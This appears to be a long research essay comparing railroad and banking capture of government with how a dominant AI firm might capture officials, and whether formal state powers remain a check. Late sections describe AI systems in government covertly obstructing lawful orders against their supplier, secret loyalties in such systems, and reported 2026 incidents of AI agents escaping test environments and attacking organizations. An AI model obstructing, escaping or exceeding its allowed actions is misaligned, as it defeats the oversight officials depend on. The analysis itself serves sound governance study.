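William Deverell argued in *Railroad Crossing* that the Southern Pacific had much less influence over politics and the press than its critics alleged. Newspapers attacked it almost from the beginning, as Kornweibel's *Book Review* (1995) recounts, and politicians of nearly every faction found it a convenient target.

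Richard White thinks the Southern Pacific's leaders were often inept. In *Richard White on Frank Norris, The Octopus, and the Southern Pacific Railroad*, he compares them to "fat men in an Octopus suit". But he accepts that the company's agents, though less skillful, did the same things as the fixer in Norris's novel, who buys judges and rigs elections.

Richard Orsi's *Sunset Limited* defends the Southern Pacific against the charge that it was a land-grabbing monopoly, according to a Publishers Weekly review. Settlers and farmers may well have gained from the railroad, as Orsi's work suggests, but that doesn't settle who controlled the state's politicians, because a company can benefit a state and also corrupt its officials.

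The revisionists can point to some large defeats for the railroad. In the 1890s Huntington wanted Congress to pay for a harbor at Santa Monica, where his company could control rail access. Los Angeles merchants preferred San Pedro. PBS SoCal's *How Santa Monica Almost Became a Commercial Harbor* quotes a local businessman who said that when the Southern Pacific wanted something badly, "our interest lies the other way". In 1896 California's Senator Stephen White attacked the company at length on the Senate floor. He proposed an amendment that would let other railroads use the harbor for a reasonable fee if Santa Monica won, as the Los Angeles Times (1992) recounts. That would have removed much of the site's value to Huntington. The Senate accepted the amendment, and the following March a board of engineers chose San Pedro.

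The company also owed the federal government tens of millions of dollars for loans that had helped build the Central Pacific. It backed a bill to postpone repayment for decades. In January 1897 the House rejected the bill by 168 votes to 102, according to the Ann Arbor Democrat's *Killed In The House*. Under a settlement two years later, the company had to repay about $59 million over ten years.

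Smaller opponents could also beat the Southern Pacific. In 1910 a group of Los Angeles wholesalers challenged a $2.50 charge that it and another railroad, the Santa Fe, added for each freight car delivered to an industrial siding. The wholesalers won at the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal agency, according to SNAC's *Board of Railroad Commissioners of the State of California*, an archival record.

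| Dispute | Who decided | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Federal aid for a rival southern railroad, 1870s | Congress | Won: the rival got no aid |
| Money set aside for its federal debt, 1878 | Congress | Lost |
| Lower passenger fares, 1881 | State railroad commission | Won a long delay |
| Site of the Los Angeles harbor, 1896–97 | Congress and federal engineers | Lost |
| Postponing its federal debt, 1897 | House of Representatives | Lost |
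| Republican nominee for governor, 1906 | State party convention | Won |
| Charge for freight cars, 1910 | Federal commission | Lost |

These disputes are among the best known, so they aren't a fair sample. But the company's losses were all in federal bodies, where California's voters and politicians were only a small part of the audience and rival railroads had their own lobbyists. These losses are therefore weak evidence of how strong the company was in Sacramento.

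Southern Pacific's leaders, Stanford and Huntington, feuded over who could use the company's political influence. In the mid-1880s Stanford took a Senate seat that Huntington had wanted for a friend. In 1890 Huntington replaced Stanford as the company's president and told a reporter that a man who wanted to be a constable thought he needed permission from the railroad's offices. Huntington was trying to embarrass Stanford, so he may have exaggerated. But the feud suggests that both men thought the company's influence was worth having.

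Even in the revised account, the Southern Pacific controlled a few matters in California. For about thirty years it could usually prevent the state from regulating its rates effectively, and it had a large say in who ran for state office. This went beyond ordinary lobbying, because voters had written strong rate regulation into the state constitution in 1879 and still didn't get it. It also went beyond regulatory capture, because the company influenced the elections that might have produced a better commission. But the company didn't rule California. It cared mostly about rates, taxes, land and subsidies, it lost to well-organized opponents, and voters were able to remove its allies.

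### How reformers took over the Republican Party

The first serious blow to the railroad's political power began in 1906, when prosecutors started investigating bribery in San Francisco's city government. President Theodore Roosevelt sent federal agents to help, according to W. W. Norton's *The Progressive Movement and Its Impact on California Politics*, and a wealthy businessman, Rudolph Spreckels, paid much of the cost. The trials forced the mayor from office, sent Ruef to prison and led to charges against several corporate leaders. Most of the bribes had come from streetcar, gas and telephone companies, but the trials also hurt the railroad because Herrin had relied on Ruef as a political boss.

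In 1907 a group of Republicans, including several newspaper editors, founded the Lincoln-Roosevelt League to take their party back from the railroad. They started by competing for convention delegates, and in the May 1908 primaries they won about 80% of San Francisco's delegates and 40 of Los Angeles's 100, according to a hostile newspaper report archived by YoreAnaheim. Herrin's side won another round of primaries that August, but the Anaheim Gazette thought his side had needed every supporter it could find.

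The League also wanted a direct primary, in which party members would choose nominees instead of delegates doing so. The legislature passed a direct primary law in 1909. Franklin Hichborn's *Story of the Session of the California Legislature of 1909* recounts how the railroad's allies amended the bill and how the same session rejected a proposal to let citizens put laws on the ballot. Even as amended, the law made the company's influence over delegates much less useful.

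The League's candidate for governor in 1910 was Hiram Johnson, a lawyer who had helped prosecute Ruef. He promised to kick the railroad out of politics and toured the state by car instead of train. He won the Republican primary and then the election, and his allies took control of the legislature.

They moved quickly because they expected the railroad to recover. On October 10, 1911, Californians voted on 23 constitutional amendments and approved 22, according to Ballotpedia's *California 1911 ballot propositions*. Voters gained three new powers:

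- **The initiative** lets citizens who collect enough signatures put a law or constitutional amendment to a vote. It passed with 76% support, together with the referendum.
- **The referendum** lets them force a vote on a law that the legislature has already passed.
- **The recall** lets them vote to remove an official before the end of a term. It passed with 77%.

Other amendments gave women the vote, extended the railroad commission's powers to other utilities, and required railroads to get the commission's permission before raising rates. The commission also grew from three members to five. Voters had elected its members for thirty years, but the governor now appointed them because the reformers did not trust voters to choose the people who set freight rates, even though they trusted them to write laws.

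The one amendment that failed would have let more officials accept free or discounted railroad travel. It lost by about 6,000 votes.

Railroad executives may have objected to some of the reforms less than the reformers hoped. Kornweibel notes, drawing on Deverell, that even corporate executives could support rate regulation by 1910. They may have preferred a predictable commission to another decade of political attacks. Deverell also sees little connection between Johnson's fairly conservative aims and those of the workingmen and strikers who had fought the company earlier. The reforms ended the railroad's dominance of state politics but didn't give all its opponents what they wanted.

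### Could an AI firm prevent a similar reversal?

Californians defeated the company without replacing their government, helped by its business rivals, newspapers it couldn't control, the secret ballot, and a faction that could use the primary.

Los Angeles merchants could oppose the Southern Pacific because they had their own money and, by the late 1880s, a second railroad. A dominant AI firm could weaken such opponents by giving its best systems to friendly companies and withholding them from others, much as railroads offered favored shippers lower rates. If no competitor had a comparable system, few businesses would dare to complain. But a firm that overcharges everyone gives many rich customers a reason to work together against it.

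Such allies are useful but not reliable. The Los Angeles Times' *LA harbor could have been in Santa Monica not San Pedro* (2021) recalls that the newspaper's publisher was a friend and legal client of Senator White, the hero of the harbor fight. Yet in 1911 the newspaper campaigned against the initiative and the stronger railroad commission. Businesses that want to limit an AI firm's power might likewise have no interest in giving voters more power.

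An AI firm's greatest advantage over the railroad would probably be its influence over what news people see. When the Southern Pacific paid one editor, readers could still buy another newspaper. If most people got their news through a single firm's assistant, that firm could make a damaging story harder to find nationwide. Reporters could still publish the story, and people who knew to look could find it elsewhere.

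The secret ballot, which California adopted in 1891, would be much harder to undermine. Before then, parties printed their own ballots, so a boss or an employer could often see how a man voted. An AI firm might guess someone's vote from his conversations with its chatbot, but it couldn't check the guess, so threats and payments would be unreliable. However, a secret vote was of limited use while the railroad could help decide whose names were on the ballot, and the company's influence lasted almost two decades after 1891.

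That is why the direct primary mattered so much. An AI firm couldn't abolish primaries without help from legislators or judges, and the AI industry's spending in 2026 didn't reliably determine who won. But a firm could give its preferred candidates better tools for raising money and persuading voters. Johnson could campaign against the railroad without taking its trains, whereas a candidate who challenged a dominant AI firm might have to do without the systems that every other campaign used.

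The reformers of 1911 also underestimated how well companies could use the new powers. In the 1920s, private power companies spent more than half a million dollars to defeat three initiatives that would have created a public competitor, Gendzel writes. In 1936, national retailers paid for a referendum that repealed a tax on chain stores. Collecting the signatures for an initiative now costs more than $2 million, which excludes most citizens. In 2020, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other app companies spent about $200 million supporting Proposition 22, which let them keep treating their drivers as contractors. About 59% of voters approved it.

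Spending heavily on a ballot measure doesn't guarantee that it will pass. California voters approved only 36% of the 444 citizen-initiated measures they voted on between 1911 and 2024, according to Ballotpedia. Gendzel finds that heavy spending is most effective at defeating measures, which would suit an AI firm that mainly wanted to avoid new taxes and safety rules. But the firm's opponents can use the ballot too, as communities did in 2026 when they voted to restrict data centers.

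## Wall Street and Washington before 2008

The Southern Pacific bought much of its influence with passes, retainers and favors. American banks also spent heavily on politics in the decades before the 2008 financial crisis, but some economists think they gained more from officials' belief that what was good for large banks was good for the country. Officials who believe this about an industry see no reason to refuse it, so it has less need to bribe or threaten them.

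Simon Johnson, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, argued in his 2009 Atlantic article *The Quiet Coup* that the finance industry had "effectively captured our government", as business elites more often do in emerging markets. He and the legal scholar James Kwak developed the argument in their book *13 Bankers* (2010).

### How banks gained influence

Finance was one industry among many until about 1980, according to *What the IMF Would Tell the United States If It Could* (2009), a post on Johnson and Kwak's blog, The Baseline Scenario. Profits in finance then grew much faster than in other industries. By Johnson's figures, quoted in No Oil for Pacifists' *Chart of the Day* (2009), the financial sector never earned more than 16% of domestic corporate profits between 1973 and 1985, but its share reached 41% in the 2000s.

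Some of that money paid for lobbyists and election campaigns. High salaries made bank jobs attractive to officials, and bankers also moved into government. Robert Rubin, a former co-chairman of Goldman Sachs, became Treasury secretary under Bill Clinton and later joined Citigroup. Henry Paulson, who had run Goldman Sachs, was Treasury secretary when the crisis came.

Johnson thought bribes were probably a minor source of Wall Street's power. In a passage reprinted in Arthur's *The economy's favorite children* (2009), he wrote that the industry had gained power by building up "a kind of cultural capital—a belief system". The effect of that belief system is hard to measure separately, because donations and job prospects also gave officials reasons to favor the banks.

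### Derivatives, capital rules and the rescue

Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays a loan. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked for public comments on whether to regulate derivatives that banks traded privately. Rubin, the Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan, and the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publicly opposed her. In October, Congress temporarily barred her agency from issuing new rules, only weeks after a hedge fund with huge derivatives positions nearly collapsed. A law passed in December 2000 exempted most of these contracts from regulation. The insurer AIG later used them to sell protection against mortgage losses, and needed a government rescue in 2008.

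The banks got what they wanted, but much of the opposition that stopped Born came from senior officials. Greenspan had distrusted regulation for decades, so his opposition isn't evidence that bankers had changed his mind.

Regulators also loosened the rules on capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses. If a bank has $1 of capital for every $30 of assets, a fall of just over 3% in the assets' value wipes out its capital. In 2004 the SEC let the largest investment banks use their own models to calculate their capital. Kwak (2014) writes in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* that this gave them more freedom to borrow, and that the SEC hardly used the oversight powers it received in exchange. It is unclear how much the change mattered, since the Government Accountability Office found that three of these banks had borrowed more relative to their capital in 1998 than in 2006.

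Kwak also describes a 2003 proposal by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, to free those banks from more state laws. The agency received more than 2,700 comment letters. Most of those that weren't form letters opposed the rules, but the agency sided with the banks and kept the central provision. It may have shared the banks' outlook, but it also depended on the fees they paid.

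Johnson's last complaint was that the government had taken great care not to upset the banks during the rescue (excerpt on WitnessLA). Paulson's first proposal to Congress, for a $700 billion fund, was only three pages long and provided no independent oversight, according to *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2013). The Treasury then bought bank shares that paid a 5% dividend for the first five years. A few weeks earlier, the investor Warren Buffett had obtained a 10% dividend from Goldman Sachs.

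The Treasury made these terms generous because strong banks would have resisted harsher ones. It wanted strong banks to take the money along with weak ones, so that accepting it wouldn't frighten a bank's customers.

### Capture without a bribe

Kwak calls the influence of shared outlook and esteem cultural capture. He describes three channels through which it works: identity, status and relationships.

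Identity matters because people trust members of their own group. In one experiment, Swiss army officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than others, even though the army had assigned the platoons at random. Many bank regulators moved into finance later in their careers, so they could easily imagine themselves in a banker's job. Until 2010, no federal agency existed mainly to protect the banks' customers. When staff from the new consumer agency visited a large financial company that year, an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of them. The person, who worked for the agency that regulated the company, replied, "No, I'm one of you." Kwak contrasts bank regulators with staff at the Environmental Protection Agency, who often join because they want to protect the environment.

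Status can influence people even when it is irrelevant to the decision. In another experiment, researchers labeled some players "stars", supposedly for their scores on a trivia quiz. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Bankers had wealth and glamour, and several Nobel laureates in economics supported the theories they relied on. Regulators who couldn't follow the mathematics had to choose between a crude old rule, which treated every mortgage as half as risky as a commercial loan, and new models that famous economists endorsed.

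Relationships matter because officials find it harder to harm people they see regularly. Bankers can afford to keep visiting after the public has lost interest. In early 2011, when agencies were writing the rules to carry out the post-crisis reforms, the chairman of Born's old agency estimated that more than 90% of its last 475 meetings had been with large institutions and corporations.

Suppose three regulators approve a bank's risk model. Anna wants a job at the bank. Ben has checked the model and thinks it is sound. Carla can't follow the mathematics, but she trusts the bank's experts because they are brilliant and she knows them socially. Anna would change her vote for a better job offer, and Ben would change his if someone found an error. Carla may be the hardest to persuade because her vote depends on neither. Kwak thinks beliefs like hers are hard to change because people don't recognize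 where they came from.

In practice, nobody can sort regulators so neatly. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, says it is hard to distinguish cultural capture from ordinary ideology. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) concedes that cultural capture is difficult to prove, because regulators always have several reasons for a decision. He also accepts that it doesn't always meet the strict definition of capture, since the industry view a regulator adopts may be a reasonable reading of the public interest.

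### Lobbying, connections and votes

Three quantitative studies have looked for the banks' influence in loans, share prices and votes. None of them measures belief directly.

*A Fistful of Dollars* (Igan, Mishra and Tressel, 2011) compared lenders that lobbied on mortgage and securities rules with lenders that didn't. It matched federal lobbying reports to data on home loans from almost 9,000 lenders in 378 metropolitan areas, and controlled for factors such as lender size and borrower income.

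| Outcome | Lenders that lobbied, compared with others |
|---|---|
| Size of loans relative to borrowers' income | 0.15 higher (the average was 1.97) |
| Share price when Lehman Brothers failed | An extra loss of 37% |
| Share price when the government announced the bank rescue | A gain of 27% |
| Chance of receiving rescue money | 7 percentage points higher (under 1% of all lenders received any) |

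Borrowers were also more likely to be behind on their payments in 2008 in areas where lobbying lenders had expanded faster.

Reckless lenders may have had more reason to lobby, so Igan and colleagues warn against reading their results as proof that lobbying caused risky lending. They found that lenders who lobbied on other financial issues, such as the security of personal information, didn't make riskier loans. This suggests that political activity in general isn't the explanation, but it doesn't show that lobbying changed the mortgage rules. They also point out that 93% of bills to tighten lending rules never became law, though most bills on any subject fail.

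Other economists raised similar doubts when the paper was debated at a conference. Frederic Mishkin suggested that the size of the firms might explain the link between lobbying and risk, and Daron Acemoglu commented on the difficulty of identifying cause and effect, according to a summary of the debate, *Discussion* (2011). In *Bank Lobbying*, Igan and Lambert (2019) reviewed later research and judged it consistent with regulatory capture overall.

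Igan and colleagues couldn't determine whether the lenders lobbied mainly to share information or to seek favors. The lenders may have sincerely believed their loans were safe and lobbied to tell officials so. But they sold a growing share of their loans to investors, which is odd if they were unusually confident in them.

The second study, *The value of connections in turbulent times* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), examined financial firms' personal connections to Timothy Geithner, then head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It counted a firm as connected if its executives had met Geithner, sat on nonprofit boards with him or worked in New York. On November 21, 2008, news leaked that Barack Obama would nominate Geithner as Treasury secretary. By the end of the next full trading day, shares in connected firms had gained about 6% relative to other financial firms, and after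 ten trading days about 12%. Connected firms lost value in January 2009, when news of Geithner's unpaid taxes threatened his confirmation.

Firms connected to other leading candidates for the job didn't gain similarly, and neither did firms connected to four other recent Treasury secretaries when those secretaries were nominated. The government bailed out Citigroup the same weekend as the Geithner news, which could have distorted the result, so Acemoglu and his coauthors excluded Citigroup and the firms whose shares moved most closely with it. This left their main regressions with only 12 firms whose executives had met Geithner and eight with board or similar ties to him. The share prices also reflect what investors expected, not whether Geithner favored anyone.

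Acemoglu and his coauthors considered bribery implausible. They also rejected cultural capture as an explanation, since an official who believed in large banks would help unconnected ones too. They thought investors expected Geithner to consult and hire people he knew, because he would have to make huge decisions quickly and with little oversight. Johnson and Kwak, the main proponents of cultural capture, were among the coauthors, so they helped produce evidence for a different kind of influence.

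In the third study, Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Francesco Trebbi (2010) examined votes in Congress on the rescue. They found that members who had received more campaign money from the financial industry were more likely to support it, although strongly conservative members responded less to donations. But banks may have donated to members who already agreed with them. A vote to save banks in an emergency is also weak evidence of why Congress had regulated them lightly beforehand.

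### When banks didn't get their way

The government let Lehman Brothers fail on September 15, 2008. Two weeks later the House rejected a bank rescue bill by 228 votes to 205, and share prices plunged. The House passed an amended version on October 3. The members who changed their votes had just seen what might happen to the economy if the banks collapsed, and that could have persuaded them even if they didn't admire bankers or want their money. Dependence on the banks explains this reversal at least as well as shared belief does.

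In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act over the opposition of much of the industry. The law created the consumer agency and extended regulation to many of the derivatives that had worried Born. So the banks' influence over policy wasn't permanent, but it weakened only after a financial crisis.

Officials may also have made an honest mistake. Many academic economists thought that free financial markets were efficient, and voters had elected presidents who promised less regulation. Greenspan told Congress in October 2008 that he was shocked to find that lenders' self-interest hadn't protected their shareholders. Banks held many of the mortgage securities that ruined them, which would be strange if bankers had knowingly promoted a false theory to officials. Kwak doesn't deny that officials were sincere, but he asks why a contested theory became so widely accepted among regulators, and thinks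 the bankers' prestige helped. However, economists who had little contact with bankers accepted the theory too.

Véron (2009), in *Crony Capitalism In America*, agreed with Johnson that people had paid too little attention to regulatory capture as a cause of the crisis. He added that every country has elites, so attacking them would do little to solve the crisis.

For about two decades the banks got most of the rules they wanted, but those rules concerned their own industry, so "coup" is too strong a word for what they achieved. Still, this was more than the capture of one agency, because the Federal Reserve, the Treasury and Congress largely agreed with the banks. An agency head who didn't, such as Born, had nobody above her to appeal to.

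### Why Britain couldn't make HSBC take its money

Governments differed in how much they could impose on their banks. Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke (2014) compared the British and American rescues of 2008. Both governments wanted all their large banks, including the healthy ones, to accept public capital together. Paulson pressured nine large American banks into taking $125 billion, although some didn't want it. In Britain, HSBC refused, and the government ended up with large stakes only in weak banks. The American government eventually profited from its investments in the nine, while Britain lost money on its largest investment, the Royal Bank of Scotland.

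Culpepper and Reinke argue that American banks couldn't risk defying US regulators because they expected to earn most of their future income in the United States, whereas HSBC earned most of its revenue outside Britain. On this view, the American rescue showed the state's power over banks as well as its generosity to them. Paulson could make the banks take the money, but he chose terms they would find easy to accept. However, the comparison rests on two countries and a few banks, and HSBC was also unusually healthy, so it needed the money less.

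### What carries over to AI firms

Kwak says cultural capture is more likely when regulators resemble the industry's staff and know them socially, when the industry has high status and a purpose that regulators share, and when the issues are technically complex. AI policy could meet all these conditions, especially if people keep moving between AI firms and government. The race with China could give AI firms the kind of public purpose that homeownership gave mortgage lenders. An official who can't evaluate a model's safety tests may have to rely on the reputation of the people who ran them, much as bank regulators relied on famous economists.

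But prestige doesn't always help the AI industry. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work that underlies modern AI, uses his standing to warn about its dangers. Finance also had critics, but they had less success with officials. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, a leading finance scholar, told a Federal Reserve conference that financial liberalization was making the system less stable. Donald Kohn, a Fed governor, criticized him, and policy didn't change. AI firms also disagree in public about how much regulation they need, so an official who admires all of them still has to choose whom to believe.

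Officials would probably fear the collapse of an AI firm less than the collapse of a bank. Banks owe one another money, so the failure of one can ruin others within days. If an AI firm went bankrupt, its models would still exist, and a buyer or the government could keep them running. Officials would have more to fear if hospitals and ministries had no substitute for the firm's systems, or if much of the economy relied on its spending on data centers. The Geithner study suggests that in such a crisis officials would turn for advice to executives they already knew, even if nobody had captured the officials beforehand.

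An AI firm might also try to copy HSBC and earn most of its revenue abroad. Losing its home market would then be less of a threat, but an American firm would still need export licenses, and electricity for its data centers at home. It could more easily refuse an order from Washington if it had also moved many of those data centers abroad.

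## Whether formal government remains a real check

In 2008 the US Treasury could pressure nine banks into taking public money because it had legal powers over them and they expected it to use those powers. A government that an AI firm had captured would still have the legal power to tax the firm, investigate it, break it up, nationalize it or arrest its executives. Because the firm leaves the offices in place, their powers remain, and a minister, a judge or a new president might one day use them.

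Chesterman makes a similar point about AI today in his review of Maas's book. States still have great power over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and the firms themselves, although a few companies decide what AI to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it.

The hope that officials will take back control depends on four conditions:

1. Officials know that the firm is steering them.
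2. They can act without the firm's help.
3. They can coordinate, so the firm can't defeat them one at a time.
4. The people and machines that carry out their orders will obey them.

Suppose a competition minister wants to break up an AI firm. She has to find out that the forecasts warning against a breakup came from the firm's own system. She needs economists and lawyers who can build a case without the firm's software. Prosecutors and other ministers have to support her before the firm turns the president against her. And if a court orders the firm to give up half its data centers and it refuses, police have to seize them.

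If each of the four conditions had an independent 80% chance of holding, all four would hold only 41% of the time. But a democracy gets more than one chance, and if three governments in a row each had an independent 41% chance of succeeding, at least one would succeed 79% of the time. This assumes that the firm does nothing to protect itself between attempts.

### How a firm could offset new legal powers

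Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, explain why formal government might be a substantial check. They model a contest between a small elite, such as landowners who want cheap labor, and a much larger group of citizens. In each period, the side with more power sets the economic rules and decides whether the country will be a democracy in the next.

The elite gets its power from spending on such things as lobbying, bribes, party organization and force:

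elite's power = *φ* × *S*

Here *S* is the elite's total spending, and *φ* is how much power each dollar buys. Citizens could spend too, but each of them would gain so little from winning that none does. Their power comes from two other sources:

citizens' power = *ω* + *η* in a democracy, and *ω* otherwise

*ω* varies randomly and represents how well citizens happen to organize in that period. *η* is the advantage that democracy gives them.

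The elite keeps spending until another dollar would bring in less than it costs. Winning is worth the same to the elite whether or not the country is currently a democracy, so it buys the same chance of winning in both cases. To do that in a democracy, it has to cancel out the citizens' advantage:

*S* in a democracy = *S* otherwise + *η*/*φ*

Suppose $1 million buys one unit of power, and democracy gives citizens 20 units. An elite that would spend $50 million under a dictatorship spends $70 million in a democracy. The extra $20 million offsets the citizens' 20 units, so the elite keeps its 50-unit advantage and the same chance of getting the rules it wants. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance. The elite can still lose when citizens organize unusually well, as it could under the dictatorship.

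The main example is the American South. After the Civil War, the United States abolished slavery and gave former slaves the vote. Landowners responded with intimidation, disenfranchisement and limits on workers' movement. They kept their plantations and cheap labor, and more effective reforms took almost another hundred years.

In a second version of the model, abolishing democracy takes more power than changing economic rules. An elite with a modest advantage gets the rules it wants but has to leave democracy in place. Acemoglu and Robinson call this captured democracy. The elite can even get its way more often than under a dictatorship, because it spends both to influence the rules and in the hope of ending democracy. Citizens still prefer democracy if it gives them public services they value.

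That last result depends on the special assumption that luck becomes rarer as citizens organize better. It also depends on the elite wanting to end democracy. An AI firm content to leave elections in place would lack that extra reason to spend, so invariance is the more relevant result. A law that lets an agency inspect AI models works like an increase in *η*. The firm can respond by hiring more lobbyists, giving ministers more free advice and offering the agency's staff better jobs.

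### When more spending isn't enough

Invariance requires several assumptions:

- Citizens are so numerous, and each has so little at stake, that only the elite spends money to gain power.
- A dollar buys as much power in a democracy as in a dictatorship.
- The elite's costs rise in proportion to its spending, so the last dollar is no harder to part with than the first.
- Democracy adds a fixed amount to citizens' power.
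- Winning is valuable enough that the elite always finds it worthwhile to compete.

The elite offsets only part of the citizens' advantage if money buys less power in a democracy, for instance because parties are harder to capture, or if each additional dollar it spends is a greater sacrifice than the last.

If the citizens' advantage, *η*, is very large, the elite can give up, and democracy is then secure. But a moderate increase can backfire, because the elite has more to lose from democracy, fights harder to avoid it, and wins more often. Even when *η* is large enough to secure democracy, the captured outcome may survive if people expect it to. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore favor changing political and economic rules together. England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 strengthened Parliament, and the reforms that came with it abolished trading monopolies. A government that inspected an AI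 firm's models and opened the firm's market to competitors would likewise make it harder for the firm to win and reduce what it gains by winning.

The first assumption fits the AI industry of 2026 poorly, because the network that wanted stricter AI regulation outspent its opponents in the midterms, partly with Anthropic's money. The model also treats the elite as united, so it should work better for policies that all AI firms oppose. It should also work better for a single dominant firm, which couldn't rely on other firms to do the spending. Smaller elites win more often in the model for a similar reason.

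AI could also raise *φ*. If a firm's system could prepare a different, well-researched argument for every legislator at almost no cost, each dollar would buy more influence, and in the model the firm would win more often. The model shows that new legal powers can leave outcomes unchanged, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

### Two rulers who took power back, and one who couldn't

Japan's emperors lived under a more open version of the arrangement in Kastner's story. The Tokugawa shoguns had governed in the emperor's name since 1603. In 1858, Emperor Kōmei refused to approve a trade treaty with the United States, and the shogun's government signed it anyway, which gave its opponents a cause. Two domains with strong armies, Satsuma and Chōshū, formed an alliance in 1866. In January 1868, Satsuma and its allies seized the palace gates in Kyoto and proclaimed the return of power to the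 emperor, Kōmei's 15-year-old son.

The shogun's army was larger, but its opponents carried the emperor's banner, so fighting them made the shogun's men rebels. Some of his allies refused to help him or changed sides, and he gave up his capital that spring. The victors then ran the government in the name of the emperor, a boy who held little power himself even though they had used his office to bring down the shogun.

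In Italy, King Victor Emmanuel III kept the legal power to dismiss his prime minister throughout Benito Mussolini's dictatorship. He didn't use it until July 1943, after the Allies had landed in Sicily and bombed Rome. The Fascist Party's Grand Council voted 19 to 7 to ask the king to take back command of the armed forces. The king then told Mussolini that Marshal Pietro Badoglio was replacing him, and police arrested Mussolini as he left. The Fascist militia didn't fight for him. But in September, after Italy announced an armistice with the Allies, German troops occupied Rome and the king fled south.

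King Farouk of Egypt was less fortunate. Britain had recognized Egypt's independence in 1922 but kept troops there. In February 1942, with German forces advancing in North Africa, the British ambassador demanded that Farouk appoint Mustafa al-Nahhas as prime minister. Farouk resisted, so British tanks and troops surrounded his palace. The ambassador brought a letter of abdication for him to sign, and Farouk agreed to appoint Nahhas. He could expect little help from the Wafd, Egypt's most popular party, because Nahhas led it.

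| Condition | Japan, 1868 | Italy, 1943 | Egypt, 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew who was in control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could act independently | Yes, with two domains' armies | Yes, with the army and police | No, British troops surrounded the palace |
| Allies acted together | Yes | Yes, including leading Fascists | No, the largest party gained from his defeat |
| People obeyed | A growing number of domains did | Yes, until the Germans came | He gave in before testing this |
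| Result | The shogun fell | Mussolini fell | The king gave in |

In these cases, the formal office was a rallying point for people who already had weapons or an organization. Rome's Senate kept debating under Augustus, who controlled the legions. Mir Qasim had an army in Bengal, but the East India Company's was stronger. In 1910, Californians had an organized faction of the Republican Party and officials who respected the election result.

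The Italian case also shows how late the check can come. The king had been able to dismiss Mussolini for more than twenty years, but did so only when Italy was losing a war. An AI firm might be safe while the economy was growing and then lose its protectors within a week.

These examples are weak evidence about the first condition because everyone in them knew who held power; Farouk, for instance, could see the tanks. A president who relied on an AI firm's forecasts might never realize that there was any power to take back.

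### An office with nobody to command

Victor Emmanuel needed policemen to arrest Mussolini. If an AI system does the enforcing instead, it might not carry out an official's lawful order.

If a tax authority replaced 190 of its 200 inspectors with a system supplied by an AI firm, a new finance minister might struggle to have that firm's taxes investigated. The system could obstruct the investigation without refusing to carry it out, by taking longer than usual, missing a foreign subsidiary or rating the case as a low priority. The ten remaining inspectors would be too few to do the work themselves, and hiring and training others could take longer than the minister stays in office.

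Hadshar described a similar possibility in her interview with 80,000 Hours. An executive whose company had built secret loyalties into government systems might never need to seize power openly, because he could tell the systems which orders to follow and which to ignore. She also worried that AI might replace the officials who would have objected, and that AI systems might have no good way to report wrongdoing.

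This is the reverse of Forethought's worry about machines that carry out unlawful orders. Human staff help in both cases, because a policeman who would refuse to arrest an opposition leader might also be willing to enter a data center with a warrant.

AI could also make officials more independent. A body like California's first railroad commission could review years of company accounts in a few days with a good AI system from another supplier. A competitor would often be happy to help a government investigate the leading firm.

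This works only if the competing system is good enough and its supplier wants the investigation to succeed. A rival might help with an antitrust case but be reluctant to help with a tax on all AI firms. Governments could avoid that conflict of interest by running an open model on their own computers, where no supplier could withdraw it. But if the open model were much weaker than the firm's, it might miss what the firm was hiding.

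The order in which a government automates therefore matters. If it gets independent systems before reducing its enforcement staff, it can check whether its instructions are being followed, but if it cuts the staff first, it may have to ask the firm.

### What governments have done in 2026

European and American authorities have begun investigating leading AI firms, though they have imposed few penalties. The largest set of new powers, under the European Union's AI Act, took effect on August 2. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can now demand technical documents from companies that make general-purpose models, test the models and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also restrict access to a model or fine its maker up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, *The EU can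 now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A firm with sales of $50 billion could owe as much as $1.5 billion. It might accept that cost to release a model ahead of its competitors, but losing the whole European market would hurt it much more.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data.

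In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic had also disclosed that Claude attacked three organizations during testing. In October the Commission asked both companies about these accidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission was planning formal proceedings by December or January, though officially it had only requested information.

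These investigations give some idea of how well the four conditions hold in Europe.

**The Commission's knowledge is incomplete.** Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in November that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies didn't always know what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). This sounds more like confusion than concealment, but either way officials can't act on incidents they don't know about.

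**Independent action is possible but difficult.** The AI Office was hiring 38 more people to monitor companies and can interview their staff, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). But the EU AI Act's most demanding obligations rely on what companies declare about themselves. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in tests.

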